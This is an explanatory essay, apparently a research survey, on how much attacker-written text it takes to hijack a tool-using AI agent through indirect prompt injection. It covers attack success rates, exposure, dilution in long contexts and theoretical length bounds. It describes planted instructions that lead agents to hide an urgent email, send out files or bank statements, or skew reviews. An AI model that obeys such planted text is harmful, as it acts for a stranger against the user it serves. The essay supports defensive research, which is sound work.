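# How Much Attacker-Controlled Text It Takes to Hijack a Tool-Using AI Agent

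## How outside text reaches an agent and how an attacker's control is measured

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a mailbox, a web search or a file system, reads what they return, and picks its next step. Strangers write much of the returned text, since anyone can send an email, publish a web page or comment on a shared document. Some people plant instructions in this text to steer agents that read it while doing a task for a user, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. If the agent then takes an action the attacker chose, the attacker has hijacked it.

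Developers decide how many emails, pages or search results an agent takes in at once, so capping outside text would be a simple defense if hijacking took a lot of it. But "a little text" can mean a few words, a small fraction of a page, one document among thousands or a single try, and in practice an attack can easily be small by one of these measures but not by the others.

### An ordinary task, step by step

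When a user asks an assistant with mailbox access to summarize the urgent emails, the software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text given to the model for its next output. At first, the context holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each tool, and the user's request. The model's first output is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case to fetch the unread messages. The software runs the call and adds the result to the context, perhaps a dozen emails with their senders, subject lines and bodies. The model then uses this longer context to produce either the summary or another tool call, for instance to open an attachment or mark a newsletter as read. Developer documentation such as Mistral's *Tool Calling* describes the same cycle, in which the model picks from a list of tools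 and the result goes back to the model.

The developer's and user's text is in the agent's context before the first tool call. The emails enter afterwards, and anyone who knows the address could have written one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public attack competition, uses this task as an example. One of the emails is a fake marketing message with the attacker's instructions in its body. When the attack works, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, which still looks complete to the user.

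### One sequence of tokens

A chat window shows messages from different speakers separately, but software joins them all into one prompt before the model processes them, according to *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson in the agents course from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The prompt is a sequence of tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Special control tokens mark where the user's turn or a tool's output begins and ends.

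The developer's software inserts control tokens to mark text that comes from a tool, but each marker is only another token in the sequence. Training makes the model more likely to treat the marked text as information rather than instructions, but nothing in the model's design forces it to. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo*, which introduced a common test suite for agents, that language models lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

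Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak role markers are. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of open models as the models read ordinary web text. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers (system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, tool output), so the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect. Then, in 200 real conversations for each of four models, they moved the users' messages from user markers to tool markers. The classifiers still gave those messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

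The result comes from models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the effect may differ in size in the largest commercial systems. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, Ye and colleagues found that the hijack rate was 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

### Where the idea came from

The software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which describes examples by Riley Goodside of a model following an order contained in text it was asked to translate. Willison traced the weakness to developers joining their own instructions and someone else's text into one string. The same flaw in databases allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name and the database runs it. Parameterized queries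 prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

In Willison's cases, a person typed directly to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never uses the system directly and the victim is an innocent user. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications built on GPT-4, and described how planted text can arrive. In passive delivery, the text sits on a web page or in a code repository until a search retrieves it. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, as with the email above. Users may also copy text from an attacker's page and paste it into a prompt themselves.

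The SQL comparison has since drawn stronger criticism. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous. A programmer can enforce the boundary between commands and data in a database because the engine handles them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the same lack of separation. It treats agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection and traces it to combining trusted instructions and outside data into "a unified input".

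### What the attacker can and cannot change

Most experiments share a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about the attacker. As *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states it, the attacker can modify some outside source that the agent may come across during its task, but cannot modify the user's request, the system prompt or the model's parameters. In the mailbox example, the attacker can write one email and nothing else.

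Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Dziemian and colleagues let participants, acting as attackers, fill only a fixed portion of one source, but showed them the whole conversation up to that point and told them the exact tool call to aim for. An ordinary spammer doesn't know what other emails are in the inbox or what the assistant's tools are called. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks on these agents, not as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in daily life.

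### Five quantities

Within these limits an attacker can have more or less control in several respects:

- Length: the number of tokens the attacker writes.
- Share: the attacker's text as a fraction of a stated whole, such as one tool output, the retrieved passages, the entire context or a document collection.
- Placement: which source holds the text, at what point within it, and at which step of the task the agent reads it.
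- Number of items: how many emails, pages or documents the attacker controls.
- Number of attempts: how many times the attacker gets to try.

The attacker's share of the text causes the most confusion, because it depends on which total is used. The table shows a single 100-token attacker passage as a share of four totals, each of which includes the passage. The 400-token email is made up. The 11,000-token context matches the upper end of the AgentDojo suite, where a task can involve up to 7,000 tokens of data and 4,000 of tool descriptions. The other sizes are based on *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which studied planted pages in search results. Its prompts held five passages of at most 450 characters each, or about 100 tokens, drawn from a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. The figure of 300 tokens per abstract is an assumption.

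| Whole | Size in tokens | Share of a 100-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| One email | 400 | 25% |
| Five retrieved passages | 500 | 20% |
| Full context | 11,000 | 0.9% |
| Document collection | about 1,555,000 | 0.006% |

A headline that an attacker needs "less than one percent" of the text can be true even if the attacker wrote a quarter of the email in question. The passage's share of the context can also change without any action by the attacker. It falls when the inbox holds more mail, while the passage's length and its share of the email stay the same.

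Length does not capture the other quantities either. Ten planted documents of 100 tokens each have the same total length as one of 1,000, but a search engine can return each of the ten separately. To describe placement, Guo and colleagues write an injection as a pair (c, ℓ), where c is the content and ℓ = (s, p) is its location, with s the source and p the position at the start, middle or end of that source. This lets them hold c fixed and vary only ℓ.

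The number of attempts matters because a model's output varies from run to run. CAISI staff repeated attacks aimed at five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% rate suggests that repetition helps a great deal in some scenarios and hardly at all in others.

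### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of trials in which the attacker's goal is achieved. In AgentDojo, for example, each trial pairs a user task with an attacker's goal from the same setting, and all such pairs make 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the result, such as whether the forbidden email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues also record utility, how well the agent does the user's task, both with and without an attack. ASR alone can mislead because an agent that does nothing is hard to hijack.

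Two attack success rates are comparable only if they are based on the same kinds of attempts and the same scoring method. The competition's rate divides successes by all attempts, including early drafts by people still learning what works, while a fixed test suite runs the same attacks on every model. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports results for 14,560 runs of one agent system, scored in two ways. Complete successes made up 5.6% of runs under one method and 5.3% under the other, but partial compliance made up 2.0% and 7.3%. The share of runs in which the attack had some effect is therefore 7.6% or 12.6%, depending on the method.

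An ASR also needs a baseline measured without any attack, because the attacker's goal is sometimes met anyway. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in long documents, including a code review task in which the attacker wants the model to approve a change. GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes with no attack and 27% with the simplest attack, so that attack had no effect on the approval rate. For the newer GPT-5.6, the paper's strongest hand-written attack reached an average of 61% across four tasks, against a baseline of 8%. Baselines are usually close to zero when the goal is an odd action, such as writing to an address the user has never seen. They deserve more attention when the goal resembles ordinary work, because an assistant may make a mistake such as marking the wrong email as read even without an attack.

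### Exposure and compliance

A hijack requires two events. The agent has to read the attacker's text, which is exposure, and then it has to act on it. Suppose that in n runs the agent reads the text e times and obeys it h times. Since it cannot obey text it never read, h/n = (e/n) × (h/e), or

ASR = P(exposure) × P(hijack given exposure).

The equation holds if the no-attack baseline is zero. Otherwise, the measured rate also includes runs in which the agent met the attacker's goal by accident.

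Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, recorded both whether an agent read the planted text and whether it was hijacked. The agent was built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and the baseline was 0 hijacks in 20 runs. With the planted text in the result of the first tool call, the agent read it in 18 of 20 runs and was hijacked in 12, for an ASR of 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60. With the text in the second result, the agent read it in only 7 runs, because in the other 13 it finished before making a second call. It was hijacked in 4, for an ASR of 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20. The ASR fell by two thirds mostly because the agent read the text less often; it was hardly more resistant once it had read it. The 0.57 is a rough estimate because it rests on only seven runs, but the fall in exposure is clear.

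Planted text can also reach a model without hijacking it. Zhou and colleagues ran 104 trials in which every planted page entered the context, on two small models with two prompts each, and confirmed no hijacks, though four trials per combination of model and prompt remained unclear. They settled on their scoring check only after looking at preliminary results, which somewhat weakens this finding. In a separate, larger test, their filter cut the exposure rate under a standard keyword search from 94% to 16%. They do not count this as a reduction in hijacks, because they had confirmed none in the models they tried. In 21.6% of the DeepSeek Harness runs, the planted content also reached the model, but the attack did not meet the criteria for even partial success.

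Exposure can be the harder step for the attacker. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted text that hasn't been tuned for retrieval rarely turns up in response to natural queries. Zhou and colleagues' 94% figure is consistent with this, because their attacker knew the kind of query in advance and wrote pages to match. Exposure is easier to achieve by email. It is almost certain if the assistant loads every unread message in full, but less certain if the assistant first lists subject lines and opens only the messages that look promising.

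Many published rates exclude exposure by design, so they don't reflect how often an agent would encounter the hostile text in real use. InjecAgent, another common test suite, gives the text directly to the model as a tool result, and AgentDojo puts it where the agent will read it if it solves the user's task correctly. Guo and colleagues ran each of their coding tasks three times without an attack and planted text only in files that the agent had opened every time. This allows a fair comparison between placements because an attack rarely fails just because the agent missed the text. The resulting ASR is close to P(hijack given exposure). To estimate the rate for a working mailbox or search engine, one would have to multiply it by an exposure rate measured there.

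## What theory says about length and control

The length of planted text might still limit what an attacker can achieve after an agent reads it. Since 2023, several researchers have derived formulas that relate an attack's length to the control it gives. Most of them studied small models and attackers who wanted one exact output. Some also let the attacker see the model's parameters and internal activations (white-box access), which someone who only sends an email can't do.

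### Fort's scaling law

A language model first turns each token into an activation vector, a list of numbers that its later layers transform. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, let a simulated attacker change these vectors directly for the first few tokens of a context. The attacker's goal was to make the model output a particular sequence of random tokens, with every token correct. Short targets usually worked and long ones usually failed, so Fort recorded the target length at which half of the attacks succeeded. This length followed a simple law:

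t_max = κfa/n

- t_max is the number of output tokens the attacker can fix exactly, at a 50% success rate.
- a is the number of input tokens whose activation vectors the attacker controls.
- f is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the attacker may change.
- n is the number of contexts in which the same change has to work at once, each with its own target.
- κ, the "attack multiplier", is a constant that Fort measured for each model.

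Fort explains κ by counting bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits, or about 15.6 bits for the 50,304 tokens of the Pythia models, a family of open models that Fort tested. A vector of d numbers with p bits each gives the attacker dp bits to set. If fixing one output bit takes χ input bits, then

κ = dp / (χ log₂V).

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. If χ were the same in every model, κ would grow in proportion to the model's width, d. All the models below used 16-bit numbers.

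| Model | Width d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Within the Pythia family, the multiplier χ stays between about 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows fortyfold. However, χ is only loosely related to width. Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B but has a lower multiplier, and Microsoft's Phi-1 has a third of the multiplier of a Pythia model of the same width.

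In Pythia-70M, for example, each vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and fixing one output token exactly takes 21.7 × 15.6 ≈ 339 input bits. An attacker who controls a single vector can therefore fix 8,192 / 339 ≈ 24 output tokens. A tool call of 48 exact tokens would require two vectors, or four if the attacker could change only half of the numbers in each.

An attacker who can only write text controls far fewer bits per token, 15.6 instead of 8,192. Fort tested this on the same model by replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token context. Fixing one output token took about 12 attack tokens, two took 17 and four took 33, which Fort averages to about 8 attack tokens per exact output token. At that rate the 48-token tool call would take about 400 tokens, although Fort did not test text attacks on targets longer than four tokens. The rate also depends on the search method, and a better one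 might need fewer tokens.

Fort concludes that tokenization protects models by limiting the attacker's options. This protection is weaker when outside material enters the model without being tokenized, as when some models insert images as vectors between the text tokens and some retrieval systems do the same with documents.

Control over activations also weakened slowly with distance. In Pythia-70M, up to 100 tokens of random text between the attacked vector and the output made no visible difference. Beyond that, κ fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, and at 2,000 tokens one vector could still fix about 8 output tokens, a third of the original number. Random text doesn't compete for the model's attention the way a user's request or a developer's instructions would, so the decline could differ in a real agent.

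### Reachable outputs

Control theory is the study of how inputs can steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a chosen state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to prompts. In its framework, a fixed text x₀ is the starting state, and the control input is a prompt of at most k tokens that someone is free to choose. The reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every output that at least one such prompt produces when the model always picks its most likely next token.

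To measure this, they take a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), where y is a target output. A model is k-ε controllable on the dataset if

Pr[y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε.

With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, for example, prompts of up to ten tokens reach at least 97% of the targets.

Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B on Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. They put a control prompt before each passage and tried to make the model produce a chosen next token. When the target was the token that came next in Wikipedia, prompts of up to ten tokens succeeded in at least 97% of cases on all three models. The success rate was at least 85% for the 75 tokens that were most likely under the model, and 46% for targets drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, which they tested only on Falcon-7B. A target's initial probability was a poor predictor of the prompt length needed, and prompts of four tokens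 or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. The 97% is also less surprising than it looks, since the model often already gives the real next word a high probability. Although the prompts were short, they were a substantial share of the text. Ten control tokens make up 56% of the total with an 8-token passage and 24% with a 32-token passage.

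*GenCtrl* (2026) extends the framework to dialogues and concludes that current models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". A model that isn't controllable in this sense can still be easy to hijack, because controllability concerns the outputs that someone can obtain from all starting states, while an attacker needs only one harmful output in one context.

### A few tokens against many fixed ones

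Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what k control tokens can do against a longer fixed text. It concerns self-attention, the operation through which tokens in a language model influence one another. Self-attention computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average over all the tokens in the context. For one token of the fixed text, let g be the total weight on the fixed tokens before normalization, and let e^α be the most weight that a single control token can draw. The k control tokens then supply at most this fraction of the average:

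ke^α / (g + ke^α)

The combined effect of the control tokens is at most the fraction times the largest vector that one control token can contribute. If the fixed text alone pulls the result further off target than the control tokens can cancel, no prompt of k tokens reaches the target. The amount that k tokens might be able to correct grows linearly with k. More fixed text raises g and leaves the control tokens less influence, although a remark in the paper's appendix has this backwards.

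Take again the 100-token passage that makes up 0.9% of an 11,000-token context. If every token drew equal weight, the passage would supply 0.9% of the average. If each attacker token could draw up to 100 times the weight of a typical fixed token, the passage could supply up to 10,000 / 20,900, or 48%. A small share of the context therefore guarantees a small influence only if something also limits the weights. Experiments are needed to show how much the share matters in practice.

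The theorem covers a single attention layer. Real models stack dozens of them with other operations in between, and Bhargava and colleagues leave that case open. The ceiling is also loose because it is calculated as if control tokens matched the fixed text as well as possible. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) explains that the theory gives an upper bound on the reachable set of self-attention, while successful prompts give a lower bound on what a model can reach. Neither bound gives the length of the shortest attack that would work on a complete model.

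### Prompt length and unwanted behavior

Attackers often care about a kind of behavior more than an exact output. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived a length for this case. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved with a small weight α and one well-behaved with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a belief. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source raises its odds by an average factor of at least about e^β, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. They prove that some prompt of

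(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average behavior within ε of the ill-behaved source, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behavior rarer adds little to it. With log(1/α) = 30 and β = 10, both within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.4 sentences. If further training made the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer, the length would rise to 4.1 sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would also add 0.7 sentences.

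Instructions from the developer help more, because the guaranteed length grows linearly with the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also make the attack harder. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat on two behaviors from a set of written personality and opinion statements. For one of them, the estimated length was about three sentences, and a default set of good-behavior instructions delayed the change by about one more sentence. No one can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so they used a copy they had trained to behave badly instead.

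Wolf and colleagues write that "limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory", which is the most direct theoretical support for a token budget. But their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, while a budget depends on the length that is necessary, and they note that shorter prompts may work. They also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training, so training may make bad behavior rarer but quicker to bring out. A limit of three sentences would also rule out most ordinary emails.

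Successful attacks have no maximum length either. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that adding harmless text to a successful attack produces a longer attack that also works, so one working attack implies infinitely many.

### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

Length also matters to developers who use adversarial training, in which a model practices on attacks until it responds safely, because producing long attacks takes a lot of computation. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines how long the practice attacks have to be. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get content that the model would normally refuse. The paper studies jailbreaks that add a suffix, a string of optimized tokens, to the end of a harmful request.

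One proof gives an upper bound on a trained model's error under attack. The bound depends on √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train is the length used in training. Attacks four times as long would therefore call for training suffixes only twice as long. The proof covers a one-layer model that uses a simplified, linear form of attention to solve regression problems from examples in its context. It assumes that the attacker can move each example only a limited distance and that the suffix isn't much longer than the original input.

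Fu and colleagues then trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the training suffixes were 20 tokens long, attack success fell by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. When the test attack used the same method as the training attacks, the success rate followed the predicted ratio on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. With two other suffix methods, the pattern held on only some of the models.

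The ratio did not predict how often one attack written in ordinary language succeeded. The attack succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 71%, 25% and 26%. Training on suffixes helped against this attack, but longer suffixes did not help more. This matters for agents because attackers often plant instructions written as ordinary sentences.

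### What carries over to tool-using agents

Fort's random target tokens are about the hardest output for an attacker to force, because nothing in training makes them likely. But developers routinely train agents to produce tool calls, so in the mailbox example, one short sentence from the user is enough to produce a correctly formatted call. An attacker can benefit from the same training. Choosing one of 1,000 plausible actions takes about 10 bits, fewer than it takes to specify a single random token in Fort's experiments. A rate of 8 attack tokens per exact output token would therefore greatly overstate the text needed to trigger a familiar action.

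Researchers already test defenses with attacks of about this size. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), a study of the hidden costs of such defenses, the inserted text had a median length of 16 to 19 words, depending on the task. A budget small enough to exclude text of that length would be shorter than one sentence and would also exclude most legitimate messages.

Jailbreaks also differ from hijacking in the behavior the attacker wants. Wolf and colleagues assume that the attacker wants behavior the model rarely shows, and Fu and colleagues study requests that a model should refuse whoever makes them. A hijacker may want the agent to mark an email as read, which is neither rare nor forbidden. It is harmful only because the wrong person asked for it, and α, the starting weight of bad behavior, does not capture that. A formula for hijacking would also have to include how strongly the model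 treats a passage as the user's words, which these formulas leave out. Ye and colleagues found that this matters a great deal.

The age and size of the models also matter. The 2023 experiments used models of 33 million to 40 billion parameters, several of which had not been trained to follow instructions. The measured values of κ and β describe those older models and are not a sound basis for setting a limit for a current agent.

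One part of the counting argument applies to models of any size. An attacker who writes *a* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* has at most *Vᵃ* texts to choose from. If the rest of the context is fixed and the model always chooses its most likely next token, each text leads to only one output, so the attacker can reach at most *Vᵃ* of the *Vᵗ* possible outputs of *t* tokens. When *a* is smaller than *t*, most of those outputs are out of reach. A cap on the length of the attacker's text therefore limits how much arbitrary content the attacker can dictate, such as a long message to a third party with every word specified. The cap sets no such limit on actions the agent can already take, such as deleting a file or forwarding the email it has just opened.

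## The share of the text an attacker controls

Even if a short instruction is enough to trigger a familiar action, an agent usually reads it among a lot of harmless text, which might dilute its effect. If so, agents would be safer with full inboxes and long documents, and attackers would need to control a large share of the text. The attention formula in the previous section is consistent with this, because more fixed text lowers the maximum that a few attacker tokens can contribute, but it doesn't predict how far the success rate would fall.

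When researchers add harmless text around a planted instruction, the attack's success rate barely changes. In other experiments, the rate roughly doubles when the attacker writes the whole source instead of adding text to a legitimate one.

### An early explanation from AgentDojo

The idea that the share matters goes back at least to the 2024 AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases in the benchmark's Slack suite, where the agent reads web pages and posts messages in a company's chat channels. The rate was 47.7% across all 629 cases. The Slack suite accounts for 105 of those cases, so the rate in the other three suites was about 39%.

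Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that the high Slack rate "may be explained" by the large fraction of the tool outputs that the attacker controls in that suite, and they charted that fraction in an appendix. The attacker plants text in web pages, which the agent then reads in full.

But the suites differ in much more than the share. Some of the attacker's goals in the Slack suite are simple, such as getting the agent to send a link to a colleague. One goal in the travel suite requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal details to someone. That attack failed in every case, often because the agent did only one of the two. Comparing suites therefore can't show whether attacks succeed because the attacker wrote more of the text or because the goal was easier. Testing this would require keeping the task and the attack the same and changing only the amount of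 text around them.

### The same questions in short and long contexts

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (*MINE*, 2026) ran such an experiment while testing a filter for retrieved text. They used reading comprehension questions, each paired with a short passage containing the answer. For each question, they located the sentence with the answer and had a language model expand the text before and after it into passages of 1,500 to 2,000 words each. The model had to stay on topic and avoid giving the answer. Of 900 questions, 694 passed all the checks.

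Short contexts in this line of research are typically 100 to 300 words long. The expanded ones averaged 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens. Phan and colleagues then ran five fixed attacks on three open models, using the short and expanded versions of every question. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced the output the attacker had asked for. The table shows the average success rate across the five attacks, with no defense in place.

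| Model | ASR, short contexts | ASR, long contexts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2% | 87.4% | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 75.5% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 73.5% | −3.0 |

The attacker's share fell a long way between the two columns. If the attacker writes *a* words and the harmless text has *b* words, the share is a/(a + b). When the harmless text grows from b₁ to b₂ words, the share falls by a factor of

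(a + b₂) / (a + b₁).

Phan and colleagues don't report the length of the injected text, so only this factor can be estimated. It would be between 4,032/300 ≈ 13 and 4,032/100 ≈ 40 for a very short attack, and between 10 and 21 for a 100-word attack. For example, a hypothetical 20-word instruction makes up 9.1% of the text when added to a 200-word passage and 0.5% when added to a 4,032-word one.

The success rate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 70.5% to 75.5% as the attacker's share of the text fell. If success were proportional to the share, even a 13-fold drop would have cut the rate to about 5%. With 694 questions, a single rate near 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the changes in the table are small, and they don't all go in the same direction.

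Success rates for individual attacks did not consistently rise or fall in the long contexts either. Of the 15 combinations of model and attack, eight had a higher success rate in the long contexts and seven had a lower one. The largest rise was 15 percentage points and the largest fall was 7. Differences between attacks were much larger. In the short contexts, the plainest attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B 37% of the time and the most elaborate one 98%.

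Models under attack often answered less accurately in longer contexts. Llama-3.2-3B answered 23% of the questions correctly in short contexts and 9% in long ones, although the attacker's success rate barely changed. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 39% to 30%, while Qwen3-30B's rose slightly.

The attention formula helps show how surprising it is that success rates stayed level. Suppose again that the attacker writes 20 words, and that each gets 100 times as much weight as a typical word of the harmless text. The ceiling on the attacker's contribution would fall from 91% in a 200-word passage to 33% in a 4,032-word one. Success rates could still stay level because a model may need much less than the ceiling to follow an instruction, so a lower ceiling doesn't reliably mean a lower hijack rate.

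Phan and colleagues also tested attacks that planted two passages in each document, one near each end. Without a defense, these attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B in 90% of short contexts and 99% of long ones, so the success rate did not fall when thousands of harmless words separated the two passages. These attacks were also worded differently from the others, so we can't tell how much the second passage contributed.

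All of these trials tested question answering. The model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, but it had no tools. Phan and colleagues tested tool calls separately, and the undefended models chose the attacker's tool in 97% to 99% of the runs that produced a valid call. That test used only short tool outputs, so the paired result may not carry over to actions.

### Longer papers under review

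Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a model read a conference submission and rated it, and the attacker wanted a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9. They kept the paper, the attack and the model fixed and varied how much of the paper the model received. With no defense, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when the model read only the abstract, 93% when it read the abstract and two sections, and 98% when it read the whole paper.

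The rise is too small to establish that extra text helps the attacker. The synthetic datasets hold 100 documents per task, and at that size the 95% intervals are roughly 85–96% for the abstract and 93–99% for the full paper. The full-paper figure of 98% is also odd, because it matches the average over all four of the benchmark's tasks, whereas the main results give 100% for paper review alone. With either value, the rate didn't fall as the attacker's share of the text shrank.

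Some defenses became much weaker as the paper grew. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added text may dilute the signal a defense relies on, or may change where the planted and trusted instructions sit relative to each other. They warn that their experiment does not identify the cause, and that telling the two apart would require examining the model's attention or internal representations. Dilution could hurt the defender, because a developer's reminder to ignore planted instructions is also a small piece of text in a long context. Extra pages may weaken that reminder as much as they weaken the attacker's text, or more.

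The wider results of the benchmark show how little the share predicts when the task changes. In paper review, the plainest attack is a single sentence of 11 words, which would be about 0.1% of a 10,000-token paper. It succeeded every time against Llama-3.1-8B, 59% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 48% against GPT-4o, with no-attack baselines of 1–3%. Plain attacks of the same kind did much worse against GPT-4.1 in the other tasks:

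| Task | No attack | Plain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 1% | 59% |
| Resume screening | 5% | 18% |
| Email summary | 0% | 0% |
| Code review | 27% | 30% |

Resumes are usually much shorter than conference papers, so the attacker probably controlled a larger share of the text in resume screening, where the attack did worse. The attacker's goal likely matters more than that share. In paper review and resume screening, the attacker asks for one of the verdicts the model has to give anyway, while in the email task the attacker wants a particular link in the summary.

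An attack's success also depends on the document around it. Liu and colleagues tested real resumes from a public collection and synthetic ones they generated with GPT-5. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the plain attack succeeded with every synthetic resume but with only 12% of the real ones. A test on a single type of document can therefore overstate or understate how much the surrounding text protects a model.

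Like the experiment by Phan and colleagues, these tasks involve no tools. The harm is a skewed verdict or summary, which a person or another program may act on.

### Part of a source or all of it

Someone who comments on a popular web page controls a small part of it, but someone who owns a website or sends an email writes all of it, so there may be no harmless text to dilute the attack. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of attacker by testing agents with working tools in a sandbox with mailboxes, web pages and bank accounts. In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email about holidays, and the attacker wants the agent to send the user's bank statements to an outside address.

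The planted text accompanied material the agent needed for the user's task in the partial-control version and stood alone in the full-control version. Li and colleagues ran 181 tasks with three standard attack wordings on 12 models. They report an unsafe outcome rate, the share of tasks in which harm largely or partly occurred, according to a language model that read the full record of the run. The table gives averages over the three wordings for six of the models and for all 12.

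| Model | Partial control | Full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5 | 4.2% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 29.3% | 37.0% |
| All 12 models | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Full control gave a higher rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and wording, and the same rate in the other. Some of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, which Li and colleagues put at 2 to 4 points for the two models they ran four times. But the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because nearly every combination differed in the same direction.

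Controlling the whole source rather than part of it raised the attack's success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points on average, whether the wording was weak or strong. With partial control, the most effective wording succeeded 17.5% of the time, more often than either of the other two did with full control (about 13%). An attacker who can add only a few lines to someone else's page may therefore do better than a page owner who words the attack poorly.

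Li and colleagues attribute the difference to dilution, in which harmless context hides the attack but also weakens it. How often the agents recognized the attack is consistent with context hiding it. With the most effective wording, they clearly recognized it in an average of 22% of tasks under partial control and 48% under full control, where the attack stood alone. However, they also caused harm more often under full control.

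The rate may rise in the second half because the source lacks useful material, rather than because the attacker's share is larger. Under full control, the source contained nothing the agent could use for the user's task, so Li and colleagues couldn't score how well it did that task. An agent that finds the holiday email can write the summary and stop, but one that finds only an instruction has no obvious next step except to follow it.

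This would also reconcile *AgentCanary* with the two experiments on longer contexts. Every context in the study by Phan and colleagues, short or long, included the sentence that answered the user's question, and even the abstract in the review task gave the model something to review. Adding more text made little difference. A planted instruction may be weaker when the source contains what the user asked for, and adding more harmless text may have little further effect. Neither group tested this directly. A test could replace the useful material with irrelevant text of the same length, which would leave the attacker's share unchanged.

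An attacker targeting a mailbox assistant normally has full control of a source, because whoever sends an email writes its subject and body. An agent that opens one message at a time will at some point read a tool output written entirely by the attacker.

### An objective spread over several pieces

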